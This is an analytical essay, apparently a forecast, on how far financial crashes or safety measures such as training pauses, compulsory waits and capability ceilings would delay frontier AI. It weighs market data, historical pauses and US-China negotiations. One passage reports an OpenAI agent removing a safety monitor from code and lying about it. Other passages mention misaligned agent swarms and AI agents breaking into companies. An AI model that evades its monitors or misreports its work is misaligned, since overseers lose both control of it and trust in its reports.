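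Companies can also be sued for agreeing to slow down. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action over collaboration among the leading AI companies. This appears to be the case in which plaintiffs accuse four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The ruling was procedural and is little indication of who will win. But the case is a problem for voluntary common limits like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. A statute imposing such limits would largely solve this, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring.

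### Are data-centre bans safety measures?

Ocasio-Cortez's bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its stated reason is the danger of the technology. The ban would give the industry a strong incentive to accept regulation.

Most local restrictions are about electricity bills, so they count as other constraints. The pause on data-centre approvals that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in Texas probably does too. Pausing approvals lets a state control where companies can build and how much power they can draw, but not what they train in their existing data centres. Abbott lost his seat in November, so his successor will decide whether the pause continues.

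Either kind of ban would take time to slow AI development. Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian operations of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that the capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. That fits with the roughly two years it takes to build a very large data centre. A national moratorium in 2027 would therefore slow compute growth mainly from 2029, unless it also stopped work on sites already under construction.

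### What would a deal with China need?

A US law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Since Amodei puts them only six to twelve months behind, opponents of a law can say that a year's pause would give away the whole lead. An agreement with China would remove that objection, but the two governments would first have to agree on what to limit. China has fewer advanced chips, so a high common ceiling on training compute would restrict only American companies. A ceiling in proportion to each country's current capacity would preserve the American advantage.

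The two governments would also need a way to catch cheating. Satellites can spot a very large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Someone would have to inspect the sites, or the chips would need tamper-proof hardware that records their use. Neither government is likely to welcome foreign inspectors in its most valuable computing facilities.

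Talks between the United States and China have only just begun. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits training, and the next exchange was due by November.

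A binding US-China limit on AI training before 2028 looks very unlikely, because training is hard to detect from a distance. The Cold War precedent is somewhat encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty against most nuclear tests less than two months after setting up their hotline in June 1963. But that treaty covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which are more like AI training, because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections.

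### How did earlier pauses work out?

Biologists voluntarily paused some of their research in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), because they feared making new pathogens. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

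The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those laboratories depended on public grants. The letter also named specific experiments, and the scientists had a plan for ending the pause within months. Nobody was yet making money from the technology. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they earn billions of dollars a quarter and compete for the same customers. No one has specified a test that would end an AI pause.

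In 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, the US government halted federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new review process replaced it. The pause worked because the government was paying for the research, though the NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had first stopped. It did not apply to research with private or foreign funding. A similar funding halt would hardly affect Anthropic or OpenAI, which get their money from investors and customers.

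Nuclear power is a closer match, because private companies were spending heavily on a technology that needed a government licence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then demanded expensive changes, many of them to half-built reactors. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the finished Shoreham plant never went into commercial operation. No company began building another reactor in the United States until 2013.

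The accident wasn't the only cause of that gap. Utilities' orders had already fallen from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. Construction already under way also continued for years, and the number of working US reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

All three cases are famous because work stopped, so they don't show how likely a government is to act against AI. They are better evidence of how long restraint lasts once it begins. The two research pauses ended within about three years, when officials or scientists had written rules that allowed the work to resume. The nuclear halt lasted for decades without a ban because each new plant needed a licence and had become a bad investment.

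## Does one kind of slowdown cause or prevent the other?

Safety rules and financial pressure could reinforce each other in AI, as they did when new safety rules lengthened the construction of US reactors and each extra year added interest to the bill. They could also offset each other, because companies would spend less in a slower race. In 2026, calls for restraint moved share prices for a few days but didn't reduce anyone's spending. The effect of a crash on safety is harder to judge because AI investment hasn't yet contracted.

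### Do calls for restraint lower share prices?

Amodei's first pacing essay came out on Saturday 12 September, and the table shows how some shares moved the following Monday. The closing figures come from iNews24's *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락* (2026), the morning figures from Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026), and the CrowdStrike figure from Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

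| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| US chip index | −5.9% at the close |
| Nvidia | −3.4% at the close |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% at the close |
| Alphabet and Meta | about +2% in the morning |
| ServiceNow (business software) | +3.8% in the morning |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | nearly +14% |

Most of the fall in chip shares probably came from news about AI, although investors had other news to react to. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5%, its highest level since October 2023. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, and traders saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. But fear of higher rates should have hurt most technology shares, and Alphabet, Meta and several software companies rose, as did seven of the S&P 500's eleven sectors.

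Some of that news was financial. Mint's *US market crash* notes that Altman had just ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, which would leave the company with less money for chips. But he gave safety as his reason, so this rival explanation also partly involves restraint.

In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson explained the split between chipmakers and their customers. If AI progress slowed, he said, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and "digest what they have", so their revenue would keep rising while their spending fell. Amazon's cash flow surged in this way when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia and CoreWeave would not get the same benefit, because their revenue depends on other companies' spending.

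It is hard to treat 14 September as the start of a financial slowdown because the losses didn't last. Nvidia and the S&P 500 reached records about three weeks later, and the cloud companies largely kept to their spending plans in October. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) reports that chip shares had already fallen 14% since June. Many investors also doubted that anyone would slow down. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposal to easing off from "200 mph" to 195.

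Ordinary financial news hurt chip stocks more. In mid-October the chip index lost about 10% in six trading sessions, according to Asianet Newsable's *SOXX Heads For 7th Straight Losing Session*. Inflation had been higher than expected, and the International Monetary Fund had warned that disappointing returns on AI could set off a correction. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, also said that access to capital might become the biggest constraint on AI. A month earlier he had said that the slowdown debate hadn't changed his outlook for AI chips.

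OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had no clear effect on share prices. When the news broke on 28 September, Intel fell 5.5% and AMD 3.7%, but Meta and Microsoft also fell, which doesn't fit Luria's pattern. NDTV Profit's *Intel, SanDisk, AMD, Western Digital Slump Up To 6%* attributed the slump to high valuations, bond yields and oil.

Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November, but index funds had to buy them that day and a broker, Yorkville Ives, had just started recommending them, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reported. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, but Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) traced this to a passage about Anthropic replacing outside software with its own, which made investors worry about competition from Claude.

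A law that investors found credible could have a larger and longer effect. The 5 November sell-off, for example, followed an election that made limits on data-centre construction more likely. If Congress put a low ceiling on training compute, cloud companies might cancel chip orders because they expected to need fewer. Safety policy would then have reduced investment, whether or not share prices fell first.

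### Can a slower race improve the companies' finances?

A developer has to recover the cost of each model before a better one replaces it. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and then earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. The table compares three cases. In the third case, customers leave for a rival's newer model after six months.

| Release schedule | Profit per model | Profit per year |
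|---|---|---|
| All companies release every 6 months | $2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| All companies release every 9 months | $5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| One company waits 9 months and its rivals don't | $2 billion | $2.7 billion |

In this example, profits rise by two-thirds if every company slows down, but a company that slows down alone loses a third of its profits. Several people in finance have also argued that a general slowdown could help profits. Billy Leung of Global X told Burgess and colleagues that a gentler pace would help companies earn money from what they had already built. Max Kettner of HSBC thought it could eventually make AI companies more profitable, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Világgazdaság applied the idea to Anthropic, which spends far more of its computing budget on research and training than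 on serving customers.

Slower progress might also lengthen the useful life of chips. In the earlier example of $100 billion of chips, two more years of rent turned a loss into a profit. But old chips lose value mainly because new ones do the same work more cheaply, and that depends on Nvidia's release schedule more than on Anthropic's. The owners would also need customers for the old chips in those extra years.

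Fixed contracts are the biggest obstacle to this kind of saving, because for now a delay mostly frees chips for other work. Anthropic can spend less only by signing fewer new contracts, and it may need better models to attract enough customers to pay for the contracts it already has. According to a Yahoo Finance analysis cited by UA.News, a pause lasting beyond January could start to affect Anthropic's results in the second half of 2027. A slowdown of a few months across all developers would probably help their finances, but one lasting years could leave them with too little demand.

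Nvidia and Broadcom would lose sales even in a short slowdown, and developers depend on both companies for funding as well as chips. The two suppliers might then provide less funding, which would offset part of what developers saved on training.

### Are the calls for safety a business strategy?

Critics suspect that calls for a shared slowdown are motivated by profit, because such a slowdown could raise profits. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for slower progress while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Amodei's September essay promised that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported outside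 evaluation but objected that preserving a company's commercial advantage "is not a safety objective".

Critics also argue that regulation would keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses his theory to criticize Amodei's plan. Testing that costs Anthropic little could ruin a start-up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions how independent the evaluators are, reporting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

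There are decent replies. Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory testing and auditing in 2023, when Anthropic was small and had no lead to protect. In 2025, a White House adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for profit. Reed Albergotti, a journalist who has covered technology companies for years and is used to their spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that its founders "aren't faking it". The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, argues that industries capture regulators slowly and out of public view, while AI policy is now debated loudly in public.

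Tabarrok's point is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also lobbied out of public view. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and the department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

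People who warn about AI can also be both sincere and self-interested, so timing alone can't establish their motives. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026) noted that the warnings came just as AI debt was rising sharply, but called it premature to infer a financial motive. The table lists evidence that would be more informative.

| Question | Profit motive predicts | Safety motive predicts | Evidence by early December |
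|---|---|---|---|
| Does private lobbying match public proposals? | It is weaker | It matches | The leaked draft was much weaker |
| Does the company want less legal liability? | Yes | No | Amodei opposes any weakening |
| Whom would the rules burden? | Newcomers too | Only frontier developers | Amodei says frontier developers, but names no threshold |
| What do the chips do during a pause? | Serve more customers | Safety work | Not public |
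| What if a rival pulls ahead? | The pause ends | It continues until the work is done | January will be an early test |

Evaluators inside the companies could answer the fourth question if they have enough access. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

On this evidence, Amodei's concern looks real, but Anthropic's policy work has also served its commercial interests. This matters for forecasting because a company with both motives will reliably slow down while both favor it, but much less reliably once a delay starts to lose it customers.

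### Would a crash discredit the people who warned about AI?

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, argued that AI progress would survive a crash but that sensible AI policy might not. He wrote soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when many people thought the model a disappointment. His argument has six premises:

1. Investment follows AI progress only loosely. Nobody can buy shares in "AI being a big deal", only in chips, data centres and particular companies. Investors overreacted to DeepSeek's cheap model, for instance, and underreacted to OpenAI's first reasoning models.
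2. Many of these investments can't all succeed. If a few countries host most of the world's AI computing, national data centres elsewhere will lose money, and the reverse is also true. Some investors will therefore make losses even if AI transforms the economy.
3. AI companies need political support for permits, energy, favourable copyright rules and government contracts. If politicians lose enthusiasm, investors will worry about losing that support, which will make the losses spread.
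4. AI looks like a bubble, so nervous shareholders may sell whatever the technology is doing.
5. The leading developers would keep going. They would have lower valuations and somewhat less compute, but investors have already committed the money for the next few years of construction.
6. AI policy experts have earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected. Politicians would treat a crash as proof that they had been wrong.

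Leicht concludes that a crash would weaken the case for helping the AI industry and the case for regulating catastrophic risks, which usually assumes rapid progress. It would also make populist attacks on AI more attractive. He advises experts who had tied their reputations to rapid progress to keep quiet after a crash until the mood changes, because insisting that they were technically right would make things worse. He has doubts about his forecast, since investors might move their money to other AI companies, and a small crash could even help if politicians learned from it to judge AI by more than its products.

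Events in the autumn of 2026 support the first five premises fairly well. Chip shares crashed while the best models kept improving, and the November election showed how quickly political news can move AI shares. Events support the sixth premise less well. In the weeks after the sell-off, California and a group of nonprofits sued AI developers over safety, and Amodei called for stricter rules than before. The case for regulation relied heavily on forecasts when Leicht wrote, but by late 2026 it also relied on incidents in which AI agents had broken into real companies, and those are no less alarming when share prices fall.

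In October 2025 Leicht and another writer, Dean Ball, had made a related argument, urging safety advocates to strike a deal with the industry before their influence faded. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that voters were worried about AI and wanted it regulated, so the advocates' position was stronger than it seemed. Leicht could answer that a worried public won't necessarily ask for the right rules. After a crash, voters might demand limits on data centres but lose interest in tests for dangerous capabilities. AI could then face more restrictions overall even as safety policy got worse.

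His argument could still prove right after a worse crash. If spending fell for a year and the next models disappointed, politicians would have a much better reason to think the experts had exaggerated.

### Would companies become more careful or more reckless?

A crash could make it easier for companies to agree to slow down, because there would be less to win. According to The New Indian Express, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models a race between two players. Each decides whether to pause based on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and doubts about whether the prize exists. An agreement makes sense in fewer situations when the winner's advantage is larger. A crash would lower most investors' estimates of that advantage and increase their doubts about the prize.

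A crash may not easily change governments' minds about advanced AI, since they want it for military and political power as well as profit. Nor does a crash always make a pause more attractive, because training a new model costs little extra when chips are sitting idle for lack of customers.

Debt could make a struggling company reckless, a problem economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion and would be worth $80 billion if it carried on carefully, which would leave its shareholders with nothing. If it instead skipped its safety work and rushed out a model, it would have a 30% chance of being worth $200 billion and a 70% chance of being worthless. The gamble would lower the company's expected value to $60 billion but raise the shareholders' expected payoff from zero to $30 billion, at the lenders' expense.

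Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has gone through a severe shortage of money since becoming large, so there's no direct evidence of what they would cut. Security and misuse detection would probably survive, because they also protect the product. Research into the alignment of future models would be easier to drop, as would a voluntary waiting period. Anthropic decided to move more than 100 people into safety-related work when it had plenty of cash. It might not have done so under pressure from creditors, who could even insist on cuts.

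Governments might step in before it came to that. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because rivals would replace any developer that failed. That reasoning works for one bankruptcy, but it would be much less persuasive if several large borrowers failed together, given how much the biggest banks have lent to the industry. The government has also supported a chipmaker before, taking a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

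A rescue would shorten a financial slowdown, and its effect on safety would depend on the terms. When the government rescued General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and demanded a new business plan. It could also require an AI company to accept inspectors and limits on training. The Trump administration, which wants to beat China, would be more likely to ask for faster development. Leicht's third premise also suggests that the public might refuse to pay for a rescue, since most Americans already think technology companies have done too little to prevent harm.

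### Why might both slowdowns happen together?

Some events would frighten both regulators and investors. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on that scale would probably lead governments to restrict training, customers to switch off their agents, and lenders to demand higher interest. The break-in at Hugging Face was too small to frighten both groups. It led to pauses in training, but investors still pushed the S&P 500 to a record in October.

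Each kind of slowdown could also make the other less likely. A crash that slowed progress could make regulation seem less urgent, and early restraint might prevent both a disaster and some overbuilding. Over the next two years, the shared causes seem more important than these offsetting effects, because a shock can affect both investors and regulators within days, while the offsetting effects would take much longer.

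If the two slowdowns tend to happen together, adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one will occur. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a major AI disaster in some period. The table gives the chance of each slowdown with and without such a disaster, assuming the slowdowns have no other connection.

| | Disaster (10%) | No disaster (90%) | Overall |
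|---|---|---|---|
| Financial slowdown | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Safety slowdown | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Both | 64% | 2% | 8.2% |

The chance of at least one slowdown is about 35%, which is 26% plus 17% minus the 8.2% chance of both. Simple addition gives 43% because it counts the cases with both slowdowns twice, and it would be right only if the two could never happen in the same period. Treating the two as independent would put the overlap at only 4.4% (26% of 17%) and give a total of 39%.

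The shared cause also means that news about one slowdown should change the forecast for the other. In this example, the chance of a financial slowdown starts at 26% and rises to 48% once a safety slowdown has occurred, because a disaster may well have caused it. If the safety slowdown turns out to be unrelated to a disaster, the chance drops to 20%.

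## How long would each kind of slowdown delay AI capabilities?

If the largest AI companies stopped increasing their spending for two years, the best models would probably fall three to twelve months behind schedule. If the companies halved their spending, the delay could approach two years. Most safety measures under discussion would cause shorter delays. A six-week training delay at one company sets that company back by days or weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use each new model to help build the next would delay progress by about two to five months. Only a shared, indefinite ceiling on capability could delay AI as much as a severe drop in investment.

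The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much later the best model anywhere would reach a given level of skill.

| Scenario | When the effect appears | Who keeps going | What comes back afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall but spending doesn't | Probably never | Everyone except a few neoclouds | Nothing to recover | About none |
| Capex stays flat for two years | After one to two years | All the large developers, more slowly | Most of it, if spending rebounds | 3–12 months |
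| Capex halves for two years | After one to two years, sooner where contracts allow an exit | Google and developers with plenty of cash | Most of it, if spending rebounds | 5–22 months |
| One company delays training by six weeks | When its next model was due | All its rivals | Most of it | About none (days or weeks for that company) |
| The whole industry waits 60–90 days per model generation | From the first model covered | Developers the law can't reach | Little while the rule lasts | 2–5 months |
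| Developers agree on a capability ceiling with no end date | When the first developer reaches it | Developers outside the agreement | Much of it, once the ceiling lifts | As long as it lasts, or up to about 14 months if China stays out |

### What does slower growth in compute cost?

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, or two days of skilled work, and that the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months.

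If compute's logarithmic growth rate halves, from 5x a year to about 2.2x, each doubling of the time horizon takes eight months in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The same improvement then takes 27 months, so the milestone arrives 13.5 months late. In the version of the model that includes human researchers, the delay is about 11 months.

This calculation starts when the slowdown begins to affect the models. Whitfill and colleagues treat the effect as immediate for simplicity, but acknowledge that developers need time to turn new chips into a finished model. A cut in orders may take about two years to affect the models. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time, from 16 hours to about six months of work. A contraction that began in January 2027 might therefore not delay the one-month milestone at all, because it would only delay capabilities that AI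 would otherwise have gained from about 2029.

A safety pause can take effect the day it is announced, but the effect fades. The company keeps its chips and researchers, more chips keep arriving under old contracts, and training can restart as soon as the company or a regulator is satisfied. A financial contraction tends to slow AI later and for longer because it reduces the supply of chips. Chipmakers postpone factories when orders fall, and new factories take years to build, so the missing chips can't be produced quickly.

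### What if companies stopped raising their spending?

Even with frozen budgets, companies would buy more chips every year. This rough illustration is based on the five biggest spenders' capex from 2024 to 2026, all counted as spending on computing power. The assumptions are that each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, that no chips retire before 2030, and that without a shock, spending would keep rising by 44% a year, the rate Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027.

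On that path, the companies' computing power would grow 5.6-fold over 2027 and 2028. It would grow 3.5-fold if capex were frozen at its 2026 level and 2.3-fold if capex were halved. The table shows how far computing power would fall behind the original path.

| | At the end of 2028 | At the end of 2029, if spending jumps back to its old path | In the long run, if spending grows again from the lower level |
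|---|---|---|---|
| Capex flat for two years | 7 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Capex halved for two years | 13 months | 5 months | 22 months |

The delay depends at least as much on spending after the two years as on spending during them. Halving spending and then rebounding fully delays capabilities less than freezing spending and then returning to ordinary growth.

A full rebound seems unlikely after a real bust. Investment in US telecoms took years to recover from the crash of 2000, and lenders who had lost money on neoclouds would probably be slow to return. Even if the money came back at once, memory makers might have delayed new factories, in which case some of it would go toward higher memory prices. But OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small part of the world's AI compute, so for a few years they could take a larger share of a smaller total if they could pay for it.

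If share prices fall but capex stays the same, none of these numbers change. Research could still slow a little, for instance if employees paid in shares left, but the slowdown would be hard to detect in the trend.

### Would cheap chips after a crash make up the difference?

A crash in demand would leave many chips without customers. The $40 billion data centre in the earlier example needs $10 billion of rent a year to break even, but its owner saves only $1.5 billion a year by switching it off. Rents could therefore fall by up to 85% before owners shut down their data centres. A developer that still had money could then rent several times as much compute as before.

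Buying surplus chips at a discount would help a good deal, but only once. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling equals about five months of growth and a quadrupling about ten. A developer that doubled its compute with discounted chips could stay on its old path for about five extra months before it needed new chips again. The surplus would also consist of older chips, which lose value every year.

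Long contracts limit who can benefit from cheap chips. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon whether or not it uses their capacity, so it could only add cheap chips to its expensive ones, not replace them.

The chip surplus also depends on what caused the crash. Chips become cheap if customers leave, but they stay scarce and expensive if lenders panic while customers keep buying. Rents for older chips were rising in late 2026, so a credit shock then would have given developers very little relief from chip costs.

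Google is the developer most likely to keep training through either kind of crash. Its parent company, Alphabet, had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its capex averaged about $50 billion a quarter over the year. Not counting dividends and share buybacks, Alphabet could have covered its spending from its own income by cutting capex by about a fifth. Google also designs its own AI chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia's financial support.

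Google's income isn't fully protected from a financial correction, because part of it comes from AI companies such as Anthropic. But if Anthropic stopped paying, Google would get back chips that its own researchers could use. The best models would then be delayed mainly by the time Google lags behind the leader, which is usually a few months. Google might also choose to slow down, since it would have fewer rivals.

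### Could one missed milestone push later ones back by years?

Several published scenarios predict delays much longer than a year or two. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a four-year delay to a one-month time horizon. Their scenario contains no crash, but the delay is much longer than after a two-year interruption because they assume that compute growth never recovers from its 2029–2030 rate. They also published a web tool that converts any path of compute spending into a path for the time horizon, so readers can try a crash and a recovery.

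An online critic of AI 2027, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described a more dramatic slowdown. AI 2027 assumed that after 2028 compute would keep growing by 2.35x a year and algorithms would improve by 1.5x a year, roughly half the earlier rates. The critic expected a far more abrupt slowdown, arguing that investors want profits and would stop funding OpenAI before it made any. OpenAI had forecast a research budget of $183 billion for 2028, more than the $155 billion of venture capital that went into enterprise software worldwide in 2024. The critic thought AI might still match the best human programmers on schedule if that was achievable by 2027. But if it took until 2028, the money could run out first, and human-level AI might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later.

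One of the forecasters replied that the cliff would be less steep, because AI that came close to the goal in 2027 would bring in revenue and sustain some investment. The forecaster agreed that very late dates deserved some weight, and gave a 10% chance that AI would not reach superhuman coding until after 2050.

Another participant pointed out that if every developer has to cut research at once, none loses customers to a rival that kept spending. This makes a financial slowdown easier to sustain than a voluntary pause, because developers don't have to trust each other to cut back.

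The critic was wrong about how much money was available. Anthropic alone raised about $105 billion in November 2026, much of it from stock-market investors. The mid-2030s also look too late for a funding freeze alone. If budgets stopped growing for good, better chips would still provide about a quarter of the old growth in compute, so a milestone one year away would take about four years, slipping from 2028 to about 2031. It would slip to 2035 only if chip progress also slowed sharply, which could happen if falling orders left Nvidia with less to spend on new designs.

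Some milestones matter more than others. Once AI can do most AI research, it may make up for missing chips, so a developer that runs out of money just before that point loses much more than one that runs out just after.

### How much of a pause do companies win back?

As a second example, suppose time horizons double every four months and a company stops all training and research for six weeks. It loses about a third of a doubling, which leaves its time horizon about a fifth shorter than it would have been. If nothing else changes, it reaches every later milestone six weeks late.

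Anthropic stopped much less than that, because its smaller-scale research continues. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better algorithms account for about half the growth in time horizon. If algorithms improve on schedule and only training compute stands still for six weeks, progress falls behind by about a sixth of a doubling, or three weeks.

Lifland's estimate is even lower. His group's modelling suggests that a six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The setback is probably shorter than the delay because Anthropic can catch up. In January it will have six more weeks of experiments to learn from than it had in November, and probably more chips. The delayed model can therefore be better than the one it replaces, and later models may arrive almost on time.

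Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause may not delay its capabilities at all. One reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader thought the pause would slow capabilities more than the announcement suggested, because Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches noted.

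A pause of fixed length also loses more progress when a company is moving fast. If METR's estimate in the Associated Press report is right and Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has doubled in a year, stopping completely for six weeks now would lose as much improvement on those tasks as stopping for twelve weeks in 2025.

A slowdown at one company barely delays the frontier as a whole, because OpenAI and Google keep training. It can hold back the best model only by as much as that company was ahead.

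### What would a compulsory wait add?

If the whole industry had to wait, a developer's rivals could not use the delay to get ahead, at least where the law applied. Lifland's group estimated how much later two milestones would arrive if developers had to wait before using each new model to improve the next. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

| Length of wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
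|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

The wait applies to every generation, but in total it delays the first milestone by only about one waiting period and the second by about two. This is probably because researchers can keep working with the previous model during a wait, at least until AI does most of the research itself.

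These estimates probably overstate the delay from the policy as proposed, because they assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Congress is unlikely to pass it before 2028, which would leave fewer generations of models to slow down. But Amodei would also let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and Lifland recommends a longer one.

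The wait could improve safety more than the length of the delay suggests. Mynavi News points out that it gives human researchers time to study a new model before that model starts to influence its successor. An equally long delay caused by a chip shortage would not give them that opportunity.

### How long could a ceiling last?

A capability ceiling causes no delay until a developer reaches it. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would stay below the ceiling until monitoring reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. If monitoring reached that milestone before models reached the ceiling, there would be no delay. Otherwise, the delay would last from when models reached the ceiling until monitoring reached the milestone.

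The delay could be long. Pachocki thinks AI may improve training methods faster than people improve monitoring. In a passage Davidmanheim quotes, he also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models improve. The milestone might therefore get harder to reach as the ceiling gets closer. One sign of trouble came in October, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

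Much of the lost time could be recovered quickly once the ceiling lifted. Suppose it holds for a year while developers keep buying chips and testing ideas on small models. At recent rates, the compute available for training could grow fivefold and algorithms could improve 3.5-fold, so the first big run after the ceiling would have the equivalent of 17.5 times the compute of the last run before it. Developers could be nearly back on trend within the length of a training run, but the jump in capabilities would be much larger than usual, which would work against the policy's aim of making progress more gradual.

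Catching up after the ceiling lifts depends on investors. If they saw no sign that it would lift, they might stop paying for chips that nobody could use to train better models. The industry would then have less compute when the ceiling lifted, so a slowdown that began as a safety measure would continue for financial reasons.

### Would China take the lead?

The delay to the world's best model also depends on how far behind the developers that don't slow down are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind the American frontier and estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones.

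The first figure relies on Epoch AI's record of released models, so it may understate the American lead when US companies keep their best models private. The second adds about 6.5 months that Chinese developers gain from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. That estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculated that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation cuts that lead in half.

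ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Besides distilling American models, they can buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that others have shown to work. If US companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to learn from. For example, if US companies delayed each model's release by an extra six months, Chinese companies would start learning from it six months later, so the gap between them might hardly change.

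Limits on compute would shorten the US lead, but perhaps by less than critics fear. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for about three months, so halving American developers' compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

We can also use these numbers to estimate how much an American slowdown could delay AI worldwide. If every US developer stopped training for good, Chinese developers could learn from the models already released and would match them in about seven months. After that, they would have no better models to learn from and would stay about 13 to 14 months behind where US developers would have been. A three-year US ceiling would therefore delay the world's best model by little more than a year. This estimate assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing as fast as American compute would have, which is optimistic because China is short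 of advanced chips.

The lag could grow if US companies get better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Coding is hard to protect because the model's edits and tests usually run on the customer's computer, where the customer can record them even if the model's reasoning is hidden. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, particularly because he doubts China would push the frontier far by itself.

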